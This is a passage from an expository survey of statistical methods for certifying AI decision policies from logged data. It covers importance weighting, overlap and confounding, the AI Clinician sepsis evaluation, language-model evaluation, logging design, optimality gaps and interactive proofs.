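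Thomas and Brunskill combine the doubly robust idea with self-normalised weights, which adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance. Their MAGIC estimator blends the result with predictions from a fitted model of the environment, in proportions chosen to minimise the expected squared error. In their simulations this error was often orders of magnitude smaller than with earlier methods. However, a small average error does not provide a confidence bound, and the bias makes one harder to derive.

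### Value functions and fitted models

Computing importance weights requires the logging probabilities, which hospitals rarely have, and the weights become very large over long sequences. Some methods avoid weights by assuming more about the environment.

A *value function* gives the expected total future score for each combination of situation and action. The true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which states that the value now equals the expected immediate score plus the expected value at the next step, usually discounted. In *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) start with a large family of possible value functions. They reject those that violate the equation on the recorded data by more than chance could explain, then find the lowest policy value that any remaining function implies. This is a valid lower bound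 if the true value function is in the family.

The guarantee depends on that condition. In experiments on two simulated control problems, Feng and colleagues got tighter bounds by describing the value function with fewer features, but they acknowledge that a smaller family is more likely to leave out the true function. A verifier can therefore tighten the certificate by making a stronger assumption, without new evidence. Jiang and Li object to this kind of method because every assumption makes the result less credible, and the data generally can't show how much error the assumption introduces.

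A fitted model of the environment raises the same problem. Hanna and colleagues use the records to estimate how situations change after each action, then simulate the target policy in the resulting model. To get a lower bound, they resample the recorded trajectories 2,000 times, fit a new model each time, and take the 5th percentile of the 2,000 estimates. This method needed far fewer records than bootstrapping weighted returns. It also works when the logging probabilities are unknown, or when most weights are zero because the target policy always picks the same action in a given situation.

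More data won't correct a model that has the wrong form. Hanna and colleagues deliberately fitted an unsuitable type of model in a task where a simulated vehicle had to steer around cliffs. The bound settled too low, and they note that it could just as well have settled too high. When the quality of the model is in doubt, they recommend bootstrapping the combined estimate (doubly robust with self-normalised weights), which approaches the true value even if the model is wrong.

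Generated data can also make an interval look more precise than it is. When Mandyam and colleagues added simulated trajectories to the real ones, the intervals became very narrow and missed the true value. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the width fell from about 1.5 to 0.008. They propose using real trajectories to correct the simulated ones, and the corrected intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repeated trials. On the hospital records, however, these intervals were no narrower than those from plain weights. They advise computing both and using the narrower, but choosing after seeing the results raises the error rate.

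### Strict or approximate bounds

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm *safe* if the probability that it proposes a policy below the required value is at most δ, no matter how its settings are tuned. An algorithm is *semi-safe* if it would be safe except for "a false but reasonable assumption". Methods that use capped empirical Bernstein bounds are safe. Those that use the bootstrap or Student's t-test are semi-safe; the t-test, for example, assumes that the sample average is normally distributed.

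Many researchers choose approximate bounds because strict ones require so much data. Jiang and Li consider strict intervals usually too pessimistic in practice and use normal approximations in their experiments. To check whether this led to unsafe choices, they deliberately generated policies worse than the current one. With 5,000 trajectories, the doubly robust method was at least as safe as plain weights and accepted many more good policies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses the t-test for its main safety check on language models, with Hoeffding's inequality as a strict alternative.

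An approximate lower bound also often errs in the safe direction, but this depends on how outcomes are scored. Suppose a policy nearly always takes an action that appears once in a thousand past decisions. A sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example of that action, and the estimate is then close to 0. If 0 is the worst possible score, this underestimates the policy, and the only harm is that the policy is rejected. But if failures score −1 and successes 0, the same sample makes the policy look perfect. Hanna and colleagues found that bootstrap bounds on weighted returns were overconfident until they rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1.

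The case for strict bounds is that nobody can tell from the records alone whether there are enough of them for the approximation to work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, fit a model to the records and generate new trajectories from it to measure the uncertainty. They prove that their intervals become accurate as the number of trajectories grows. In a small grid world with a cliff, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 72% of trials with 50 trajectories, 86% with 100, 88% with 200 and 95% with 500. Resampling the original trajectories gave 93% coverage even with 50, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Wang and colleagues could measure these rates only because they knew the true value in their simulation, whereas a hospital with 50 trajectories would have only the interval.

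Hanna and colleagues recommend strict bounds when safety must be guaranteed and there are enough records. When there are too few records, an approximate bound can still help a clinic decide whether to test an adviser in a small supervised trial, which would produce direct evidence. An approximate bound shouldn't be the basis for a certificate with a stated error rate unless the certificate also names the approximation.

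In the clinic example, the doubly robust bound was 0.764 with the normal approximation and 0.706 with empirical Bernstein, so the choice of method matters only for thresholds between those values. Both bounds are above the doctors' 0.65, so a clinic that just wants an improvement can accept the adviser using empirical Bernstein. A clinic that needs 0.75 would have to rely on the normal approximation or collect more records. If the success rates stayed the same, about 2,600 records would bring the empirical Bernstein bound to 0.75.

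## Checking that the records cover the new policy

A clinic can use old records to certify a new policy only if the records have enough *overlap* with it, meaning that the logging policy often took the actions the new policy would take. The clinic can check this before looking at any outcomes, because importance weights depend only on the two policies' action probabilities.

### Effective sample size

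Suppose the doctors chose treatment B for 10% of patients and treatment A for the rest, and a new adviser would choose B for 90%. A record of B then has a weight of 9, and a record of A has a weight of 1/9. The *effective sample size* is

number of records / average squared weight.

The average squared weight here is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1/81 = 8.11, so 1,000 records are worth about 123 direct tests. If the two policies were identical, every weight would be 1 and the records would be worth 1,000 tests.

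Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) explain in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* that this formula approximates the number of direct tests that would be as precise as a self-normalised estimate. It ignores the outcomes, so it is only a guide. In the earlier example of tablets and injections, it gives 308. Based on the actual variances, the self-normalised estimate from the 1,000 records is as precise as about 370 direct tests, while the estimate with plain weights is only as precise as 76.

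Metelli and colleagues also derive a lower bound that depends on the effective sample size. For scores between 0 and 1, its margin is

√((1 − δ) / (δ × effective sample size)).

The bound holds without a limit on the largest weight. When 1% of the clinic's patients had a condition for which the doctors almost never gave injections, Hoeffding's margin was 31, while this bound's margin is 0.43. Capping the weights gave a smaller margin of 0.155.

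The bound requires the true average squared weight, which a sample can badly underestimate. Suppose the doctors chose B once in 10,000 cases and the adviser would choose it half the time. A sample of 1,000 records has a 90% chance of containing no B at all. Every weight is then about 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the usual estimate of the effective sample size is 1,000, but the true figure is 0.4. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here.

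Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) survey this problem across several sciences in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*. They distinguish thin overlap, which more data can overcome, from gaps, where the logging policy never took an action that the adviser would take. With a gap, the clinic can only estimate a range for the adviser's value. If the adviser would take untried actions in 5% of cases, that range is 5 percentage points wide even with unlimited records, unless the clinic makes further assumptions about those actions.

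### Long sequences of decisions

The weights for the decisions in a sequence multiply, and so do their average squared weights if the decisions are independent. Over ten decisions like the one above, the average squared weight is 8.11^10, so one effective test needs about 1.2 billion records. Chen and colleagues point out that this growth is exponential even with good overlap at each step. An average squared weight of 1.25 per decision becomes about 70,000 over 50 decisions.

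A better estimator can't avoid this without further assumptions. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove a *minimax lower bound*, meaning that every estimator's worst-case error is at least this large. Their proof covers single decisions and uses two arguments.

Actions missing from the records limit how accurate any estimator can be. Suppose the target policy chooses from some group of actions with probability q, and the records contain no actions from that group with probability m. For scores between 0 and 1, the worst-case mean squared error is then at least q²m/4, because records without those actions can't distinguish two environments that differ only in how those actions score.

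The second concerns noise. With many records, the worst-case mean squared error can't fall below the average of the squared weight times the outcome's variance, divided by the number of records. If outcomes vary equally after either treatment, 1,000 records in the 10% and 90% example give the same precision as an average of 123 such outcomes. Poor overlap therefore limits any estimate made from the records, including estimates that don't use weighting.

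The same bound applies to sequences of treatments if the clinic assumes nothing about how treatments combine, because each series of ten treatments is then a separate action. The adviser would give B at least seven times to 99% of patients. The doctors did this for about nine patients in a million, so 1,000 records will almost certainly contain no such patient. The worst-case root-mean-square error is then at least 0.49, which is hardly better than ignoring the records and guessing 0.5.

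### Assumptions that make up for poor overlap

The exponential growth disappears if the recorded situation contains everything about the past that affects the future, which is called the *Markov property*. The verifier can then weight each decision by how often the two policies reach that situation and take that action, instead of multiplying weights over the whole history. In the simplest case, each treatment affects only that day's score, so the clinic can estimate the ten daily averages separately. For each day, records from 1,000 patients then give as much information as about 123 direct tests.

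The outcomes may not show that this assumption is false. If B becomes toxic at the seventh dose, nearly all of the adviser's patients will suffer, but the doctors' records will probably contain nobody who received seven doses, so the daily averages and the certificate will look normal.

Another common assumption is that the value function is *linear*, a weighted sum of a few recorded features. Suppose half the patients received a dose of 1 and half a dose of 2, and the adviser would give everyone a dose of 4. Importance weighting can't estimate the effect of that dose, because nobody received it. But if the average score is a straight line in the dose, the clinic can extend the line to 4. The variance of the prediction is 1 + (4 − 1.5)² / 0.25 = 26 times that of the same number of direct tests, so 1,000 records give about as much precision as 38 direct tests. If the benefit levels off above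 a dose of 3, the prediction will be wrong and the records won't show it.

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, find the corresponding factor for decisions with lasting effects. They study LSTDQ, a standard algorithm that fits a linear value function to the Bellman equation. Apart from smaller terms, its error is proportional to √(C × ln(1/δ) / n), where C measures how well the recorded features cover those that matter under the target policy. They calculate C by using a linear model of the data to predict how the average features change over time. C stays the same when the features are rescaled, unlike one earlier measure. It also avoids a stronger assumption that other measures needed, that each step of the Bellman equation turns any linear function into another linear one.

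The result still assumes that the true value function is linear. Its main theorem also leaves out constant factors and holds only when the sample is large enough. The result helps explain when linear evaluation will work, but a verifier can't compute a certificate directly from it.

### Unknown logging probabilities

A clinic without the logging probabilities has to estimate them. In simple cases, the estimates work better than the true probabilities. Li and colleagues compare weights based on the true probabilities with weights based on the frequencies in the records. In the tablets-and-injections example, the true probabilities give a variance of 2.11 per record, while the observed frequencies give about 0.42 with many records. If 230 of 1,000 patients received injections instead of the expected 200, using the observed frequency of 23% corrects for the surplus.

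The advantage can disappear when there are many actions and few records of each. Real patients also differ in many ways, so the clinic needs a statistical model to estimate the probabilities of the doctors' choices, and the model's errors multiply over a series of decisions. If the model puts each probability 10% too low, the weight for a series of 14 decisions is more than four times too large. The strict bounds in the previous section assume exact weights, so a certificate that uses estimated weights needs a separate allowance for their error.

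### Causes missing from the records

A more serious problem arises when doctors act on information that nobody recorded. Suppose half the clinic's patients are robust and half are frail. The doctors can tell which are which, but the records don't include this information. They give injections to 35% of robust patients and 5% of frail ones, or 20% overall. Injections work no better than tablets, since about 92% of robust patients and 38% of frail ones recover with either treatment.

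Seven out of eight patients who receive injections are robust, so 85% of them recover, compared with 60% of those on tablets. These are the success rates in the earlier example, and weighting again gives the adviser a value of 0.80. The adviser's true value is 0.65, the same as the doctors', because the treatments are equally good. With 1,000 records, Hoeffding's lower bound is 0.645, which happens to be below the true value. With a million records, the interval around the wrong estimate is narrower, so the lower bound rises to 0.795, which is above the true value.

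No statistical test can confirm that the records include every such cause. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) recommend asking clinicians whether the records omit anything that guides their decisions. They add that analysts can lose recorded information by summarising it too crudely. They grouped intensive-care patients into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy, then repeated the process with different random starts for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

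A clinic can still get a valid bound if it can limit how much the hidden information affected treatment. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, assumes that this information changed the odds of any patient's treatment by at most a chosen factor. With a factor of 2, a patient's true chance of an injection could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.33 instead of 0.2. The clinic then calculates the worst case by giving failures the most weight and successes the least weight that these limits allow.

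In the example, this lowers the success rate of injections from 0.85 to 0.73 and that of tablets from 0.60 to 0.54. Ignoring sampling error, the adviser's value is then at least 0.69, so the adviser would still beat the doctors. The advantage disappears at a factor of about 2.4. Without a limit on the factor, the records show only that the value is between 0.23 and 0.91.

The clinic can't determine from the records which factor to use, so someone who knows how the doctors work has to judge it. The allowance also multiplies over a sequence of decisions, so a factor of 2 for each decision could change the weight for ten decisions by a factor of up to about 1,000.

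### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is an infection that causes life-threatening organ damage. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a system that learned a dosing policy from hospital records. They used off-policy evaluation to argue that this policy was better than the doctors'.

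They trained the system on 80% of 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Every four hours, for up to three days, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of doses. Survival scored 100 and death −100, with a small discount for later outcomes. They built 500 versions and evaluated each on the remaining 20%, using self-normalised weights and the bootstrap. They kept the version with the highest 95% lower bound and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units.

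On this second set of records, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the AI's treatments was "on average reliably higher". They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the AI's recommendations.

The estimate's size is a reason to doubt it. An average score of 84.5 would mean that at most about 8% of patients died, half the 16.4% hospital mortality in those records. As the same paper mentions, for 10 to 15 years new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce deaths.

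Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, had already tested a similar policy on the Boston records. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received the recommended treatment at every step, so the others had a weight of zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a nonzero weight. With 25 equally weighted patients, Hoeffding's margin would be 49 points on the scale from −100 to 100, larger than the AI Clinician's reported advantage of 28.

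The AI Clinician's second set of records was about 20 times as large, so at the same rate it would contain about 500 matching patients. Komorowski and colleagues also gave the policy a 1% chance of choosing something other than the recommended action during evaluation, so that no weight was exactly zero. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single departure from the recommendation makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. Patients who matched throughout would therefore still largely determine the estimate.

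Such patients may be unusual. In the test by Gottesman and colleagues, one self-normalised estimate was highest for a policy of never giving either drug, because the patients who had received neither were the least ill. They also found that mortality was lower when doctors' doses matched the recommended ones, even when the recommendations came from a random policy or the no-treatment policy. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the doses patients received.

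Jeter and colleagues (2019) made a related criticism of the AI Clinician itself, that in most runs its evaluation method rated giving no drugs above the doctors' treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI policy doesn't benefit in the same way, because it gives more vasopressors than the doctors did. They also objected that Jeter's group had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

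In the same reply, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This answers the concern that the policy recommends things doctors never do, but it is weak evidence about whole courses of treatment. Even if doctors had chosen the recommended action half the time, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received it at 14 decisions in a row. They also reported simulations in which the fitted model reproduced the observed mortality almost exactly (22.47% against 22.5%). Those simulations followed the doctors' policy, so they didn't test the model's predictions for the AI's policy.

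The result was also sensitive to the estimate of the doctors' policy. When Komorowski and colleagues re-estimated that policy with 500 different groupings of patients, keeping the AI policy fixed, the AI's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time. They acknowledged that their bootstrap intervals could be biased, but considered the method safe enough for healthcare. Hanna and colleagues, whose work they cited in support, prefer strict bounds in healthcare where the data allow. The evaluation justified further study of the AI policy, but it did not establish with 95% confidence that the policy would save more patients. The system's creators wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

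Prospective testing has so far focused on safety and practicality. Veeva's trial listing *AI Clinician XP2* describes a first study in which off-duty doctors reviewed recommendations for current British patients, and a second that puts the system at the bedside in four intensive care units. According to Veeva's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, the purpose of showing recommendations to doctors is to assess acceptability and technical feasibility before future trials. Such a study can't determine whether the policy saves lives. A June 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still calls for prospective evaluation of such systems before deployment.

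### Language models

For a language model, the action is a whole response, so the number of possible actions is enormous. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens*, the words or word fragments the model produces one at a time, so small differences between two models multiply. If the average squared weight is 1.05 per token, it is about 17,000 for a 200-token response, and 1,000 scored responses provide less than a tenth as much information as one direct test. Many companies also don't reveal their models' probabilities.

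Unlike hospitals, evaluators of language models can give old prompts to a new model and collect its responses without affecting anyone, but they still lack human scores for those responses. With prediction-powered inference, they could score the new responses with an AI judge and correct the result using human scores of the old ones. The correction is right only if the judge's average error is the same for both models. If the judge overrates the old model by 5 points and the new one by 15, the corrected estimate is still 10 points too high.

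In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) weight the old responses by their similarity in meaning to the new ones. They convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then choose weights that bring the old collection as close as possible to the new one. They use these weights to average the judge's errors. In their experiments on simulated data and real evaluation tasks, this method was more accurate than importance weighting or the usual correction.

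They prove that the estimate approaches the true value if either the weighted old responses come to match the new ones or the judge's scores become accurate. This guarantee is weaker than a bound with a chosen error rate. Similarity in meaning can also mislead, because two calculations that differ in one digit may be almost identical as text even though only one is correct.

Agents that browse websites or run programs are harder to evaluate because each action changes what they see next. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a simulator on recorded sessions and let the new agent act in it, in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. Their simulator ranked agents accurately on several kinds of task, but errors at one step can still carry over to the next. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that any of the agents is good enough to use.

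Hidden causes affect usage logs too. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of readers who like concise summaries, choose a model known for them and then rate it highly. However large the log is, its ratings mix the model's quality with its users' tastes. They prove that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, combined with replayed prompts, can solve the problem. The experiment shows how people score a given response when they haven't chosen the model, and the replays show which responses each model would give. Once these two sources have determined the answer, the large log can make the estimate more precise.

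The proof assumes that the experiment covers the kinds of response each model produces, and that users' unrecorded characteristics don't affect the response to a given prompt. The second assumption generally fails in long conversations, where users' reactions affect the model's next input.

### Designing the logging policy

An organisation that expects to evaluate new policies later can collect better records now. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which logging probabilities minimise the error of a plain weighted estimate. If neither the target policy nor the success rates are known, the safest choice is to give every action the same probability. If both are known, the best logging policy chooses each action in proportion to

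target policy's probability × √(success rate).

For the clinic's adviser, which would give injections to 80% of patients, the results are as follows.

| Logging policy | Share of injections | Success rate while logging | Direct tests that 1,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' policy | 20% | 0.65 | 76 |
| Equal probabilities | 50% | 0.725 | 320 |
| Adviser's own policy | 80% | 0.80 | 1,000 |
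| Best logging policy | 83% | 0.807 | 1,020 |

The best policy is slightly more informative than testing the adviser directly, and more patients recover while it runs. In practice, the clinic doesn't know the success rates in advance and has to use rough estimates.

Even rough estimates of success rates can help greatly when there are many actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and a target policy that chose among the best ten. 1,000 records from a logging policy that concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated success rates gave as accurate an estimate of the target policy's performance as 100,000 records from random choices among all items. A concentrated logging policy may miss items that a later target policy favours. For organisations that can't use the ideal probabilities, Douglas and colleagues suggest policies that favour promising actions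 to an adjustable degree.

A hospital can't randomise freely, but doctors could agree to choose at random between treatments they consider equally suitable, and record the probabilities. In the example of ten decisions, raising the share of treatment B from 10% to 30% would reduce the records needed for one effective test from 1.2 billion to about 22,000. Random choices with recorded probabilities also remove the problem of hidden causes, because nothing the doctors noticed about a patient could have influenced the treatment.

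## Bounding the distance from the best policy

A lower bound on value can show that a policy is good enough, but it can't show whether a much better one exists. If the clinic's adviser has a lower bound of 0.761, the best available policy might succeed in 80% of cases or in 99%. The *optimality gap* is the best policy's value minus the value of the policy under test. To bound it, the verifier needs an upper bound U on the best policy's value as well as the lower bound L on the adviser's:

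gap ≤ U − L.

Scores never exceed 1, so U = 1 is always valid and the adviser's gap is at most 0.239. A smaller U requires evidence about policies other than the adviser's.

### A gap with two treatments

In the earlier example of tablets and injections, where all patients are alike, the adviser has a value of 0.80. The best policy always gives injections and has a value of 0.85, so the adviser's gap is 0.05.

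A verifier who doesn't know these values tests the adviser, tablets alone and injections alone on 1,000 patients each, and the observed success rates happen to equal the true ones. The verifier assigns half of δ = 0.05 to the lower bound and half to the upper bound, which makes each Hoeffding margin 0.043. The adviser's lower bound is 0.757. Tablets succeed in 60% of cases and injections in 85%, so their upper bounds are 0.643 and 0.893. U is the larger of these, 0.893, so the gap is at most 0.136.

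The verifier doesn't have to divide the error rate again between the two treatments, because U is too low only if the upper bound for the better treatment is too low. That is a single bound, even though the verifier doesn't know in advance which one it is. The same holds for 20 treatments, although the verifier would have to test all 20.

If patients differ, a policy that matches treatments to patients may do better than giving everyone the same treatment. If tablets would cure everyone for whom injections fail, such a policy could succeed every time. The clinic has to decide which policies count as available. With ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 1,024 kinds of patient and 2^1,024 ways to assign the two treatments. Nobody can test them all, so the verifier needs another way to bound how well the best policy performs.

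### Solving sampled problems

For some kinds of advice, a computer can work out how every alternative would have done. Suppose a freight company must position its trucks each morning before it knows the day's orders. Given a day's orders, a planner can calculate the cost of any arrangement of trucks. Choosing the arrangement is a *stochastic program*, a problem in which one must choose a decision x before a random event ξ to get the best expected score f(x, ξ). There are usually too many possible events to find the best decision exactly. But for a sample of n events, a computer can often find the decision with the best average score, called the sampled optimum.

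Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, prove that the sampled optimum is too optimistic on average. They minimise costs, but for scores the inequality is

E[max over x of the sample average of f(x, ξ)] ≥ max over x of E[f(x, ξ)].

The right-hand side is the true value of the best decision. The computer includes that decision in its comparison, so the sampled optimum is at least as high as the decision's average on the same sample. The expected value of that average is the decision's true value. The proof requires almost no assumptions about the problem. Mak and colleagues also show that the average amount by which the sampled optimum exceeds the true optimum never grows as the sample gets larger.

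Bayraksan and Morton (2009), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, give a simple example of this bias. A decision-maker picks a number between −1 and 1, and the score is that number times a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Every choice has an expected score of 0, but after n draws the best choice in hindsight appears to earn about 0.8/√n per draw, or 0.08 when n = 100. The same selection bias makes the best of many tested policies look too good. It is useful here because an upper bound may exceed the best value.

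To bound the gap of a given decision, Mak and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Fix the decision to be judged.
2. Draw a batch of n random events and find the decision with the best average score on it.
3. Subtract the judged decision's average score on the same batch. The expected value of this difference is at least the true gap.
4. Repeat with about 30 independent batches, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the differences.
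5. Report the mean plus 1.70 × standard deviation / √30 as an approximate 95% upper bound on the gap.

If the differences have a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.011, the gap is at most about 0.023.

Scoring both decisions on the same events helps greatly, because a hard day lowers both scores and the difference varies much less. In a freight model with about 10^12 possible scenarios, Mak and colleagues obtained a bound of 187 on the gap, less than 0.1% of the total cost of about 254,000. Using separate samples for the two averages gave a bound of 2,616, and they calculate that matching the precision of the first method would take about 1,300 times as many samples. In a harder telecommunications problem, the bound was still 8% of the cost after nearly 44 hours of computing with batches of 1,000 events. A bound this wide could mean that the decision is poor or that the sampled optimum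 is still too optimistic, and the interval doesn't show which.

Bayraksan and Morton report that the 30-batch method tends to be conservative. When solving 30 problems takes too much computation, they offer versions with one or two batches, which estimate the sampling error from individual events. The single-batch version is sometimes less conservative, so they recommend two batches when caution matters most.

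All these versions rely on large-sample approximations. If scores lie between 0 and 1, one sample also gives a strict bound. The Hoeffding margin is twice its usual size because the bound concerns a difference between two scores. For 1,000 events at δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.077, so the gap is at most the sampled difference plus 0.077, however many decisions the computer compares. But with very flexible decisions, the sampled optimum may be close to a perfect score, which makes the bound too large to be useful, though still valid.

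The method also fails if the decision being judged was chosen using the same events that are used to judge it. A decision that is the sampled optimum would show a gap of zero on its own batch. The computer must also find the true sampled optimum, or a proven limit on its score, because a solution that is only good makes the gap look too small. The method also needs the score of every alternative for each event. This requirement is reasonable for trucks, whose positions don't affect which orders arrive, but a clinic sees only the outcome of the treatment it gave.

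*Assessing Policy Quality in Multi-stage Stochastic Programming* (Chiralaksanakul and Morton, 2003) extends the approach to policies for making a series of decisions as new information arrives.

### Certificates issued before each episode

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns by trial and error how its actions affect what happens next, and its performance can drop sharply while it explores. A doctor supervising an algorithm that chooses treatments would therefore want to know how good its current policy is before the next patient arrives. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) designed algorithms that provide two certificates before every episode, such as one patient's course of treatment. The *return certificate* is an interval for the policy's expected total score. The *optimality certificate* is an upper bound on how far that expected score falls below the best policy's.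 With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate is correct in every episode.

The algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment that are consistent with its experience. It uses the most favourable models to calculate an optimistic value for each action, and follows the policy with the highest optimistic value. The least favourable models give a pessimistic value for that policy. If the true environment is in the set, no policy can do better than the optimistic value and the chosen policy can do no worse than the pessimistic one, so the difference between the two values bounds how far the chosen policy is from the best one.

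Suppose 70% of 900 patients given tablets recovered, and 80% of 100 patients given injections recovered. The margins are 0.06 for tablets and 0.18 for injections, wide enough to stay valid through repeated checks. The optimistic values are 0.76 for tablets and 0.98 for injections, so the algorithm chooses injections. The pessimistic value for injections is 0.62, so the return certificate is 0.62 to 0.98, and the optimality certificate is the width of that range, 0.36.

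In this small case, the clinic could get a tighter bound by comparing injections directly with the only alternative. If tablets are better, they are better by at most 0.76 − 0.62 = 0.14, and if they aren't, the gap is zero. A series of decisions allows too many alternative policies to compare one at a time, so the algorithm works backwards from the last decision. In each situation, it adds the immediate score to the expected value of what follows, using favourable estimates for the optimistic value and unfavourable ones for the pessimistic value.

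The certificates remain valid even though the algorithm chose its policy using the same data, because the set of models bounds the value of every policy at once. An ordinary evaluation of a fixed policy would not be valid here, because it assumes the policy was chosen independently of the data.

A certificate stating that the gap is no larger than the maximum possible score would always be correct. To rule out such useless answers, Dann and colleagues also require a limit on the total size of the certificates or on how often they exceed a given threshold. For an environment with S situations, A actions and H decisions per episode, the number of episodes their algorithm needs to get within ε of the best policy grows as

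S × A × H² / ε² + S² × A × H³ / ε,

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 situations, 2 actions and 5 decisions, each scored between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.5 on the total score gives about 52,000 episodes. With 1,000 situations, 10 actions and 10 decisions, a tolerance of 1 gives about 10 billion. These are worst-case guarantees, and the algorithm may learn faster in practice, but they show why the method suits small problems.

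A second algorithm accounts for each patient's background, assuming that scores and the chances of moving between situations are linear functions of recorded features. Its certificates can be tight for common kinds of patient and wide for unusual ones, so a doctor can take over when one is too wide. Steier likewise recommends deploying the policy only when its certificate is below the tolerance, and otherwise collecting more data. Both figures concern the expected score, so a good certificate doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the next patient.

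An outside verifier could recompute the certificates, but only with full records and a complete list of situations, which nobody can write for an adviser that holds open-ended conversations. A linear model of the features would remove the need for a list, but only if somebody could justify that model.

### Choosing among a few actions

When there are only a few actions, a verifier can try to show that one of them is the best, which would make its gap zero. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this for AI agents that have failed partway through a task. They save the agent's state after the failure and run each recovery action many times from that state. The agent can take actions such as retrying the step, checking its current result or handing over to another agent.

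With n runs of each of k actions, Hoeffding's inequality gives

ρ = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)),

and with probability at least 1 − δ, every action's average is within ρ of its true success rate. An action whose average is more than 2ρ above all the others must then be the best. If no action has such a lead, the rule gives no verdict.

Solving for n gives 2 ln(2k/δ) / lead². For three actions at δ = 0.05, an observed lead of 0.40 requires 60 runs per action, a lead of 0.10 about 960, and a lead of 0.06 about 2,660. Reliable certification takes more runs, because the observed lead may fall short of the true one.

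Xu and colleagues tested the rule at two margins. When the best action's true success rate was 0.40 above the next, the rule certified it 97.9% of the time with 128 runs per action. When the margin was 0.06, the rule certified it less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per action. They report that margins in agent-recovery experiments are typically 0.05 to 0.10, so certifying the best action would take hundreds or thousands of runs of each action, far more than is currently practical for evaluators. Sharper bounds would reduce the number of runs needed, but it would still grow with the inverse square of the margin, for the same reason as when testing a policy against a threshold.

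Exact ties are impossible to certify. A tiny change to one action's success rate would break the tie but barely change the data, so a procedure with error rate δ can declare a tie with probability at most δ, however many runs it uses. A verifier can instead certify that an action is within 0.05 of the best by showing that no other action's upper bound is more than 0.05 above the chosen action's lower bound. Two actions with equal averages would both qualify after about 3,800 runs of each.

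The best action may still be a bad one. Xu and colleagues prove that two actions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same pattern of wins and ties as two with rates of 0.2 and 0.1, so a record of which action won can't be used to tell the pairs apart. In one experiment, they used 12 saved failures and one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with one attempt at each recovery action. Repeated comparisons agreed on the best action or actions 85.4% of the time, but the selected actions succeeded in only 1.4% of later attempts. The comparisons agreed only when every action had failed in both, leaving all the actions tied. A user who needs successful recoveries therefore needs a lower bound on the success rate as well as a small gap from the best action.

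### Help from an untrusted prover

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who offers an AI model for $1,000,000 and reports that it is 80% accurate. The buyer can check the reported accuracy on a modest number of fresh cases, but might have to repeat the seller's work to find out whether a much better model was possible.

In *PAC verification*, the seller helps with this comparison, but the buyer doesn't have to trust the seller. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced it for rules that predict a yes-or-no label. A rule's *loss* is its error rate. The verifier wants a rule whose loss is at most ε above the lowest loss in some class of rules, such as all decision trees of a certain size. It draws its own labelled cases, exchanges messages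 with the prover, and finally accepts a rule or rejects. For every distribution of cases, two conditions must hold:

- *Completeness*: if the prover is honest, the verifier accepts a rule within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.
- *Soundness*: whatever the prover does, and however much computing power it has, the verifier accepts a rule that is worse than this with probability at most δ.

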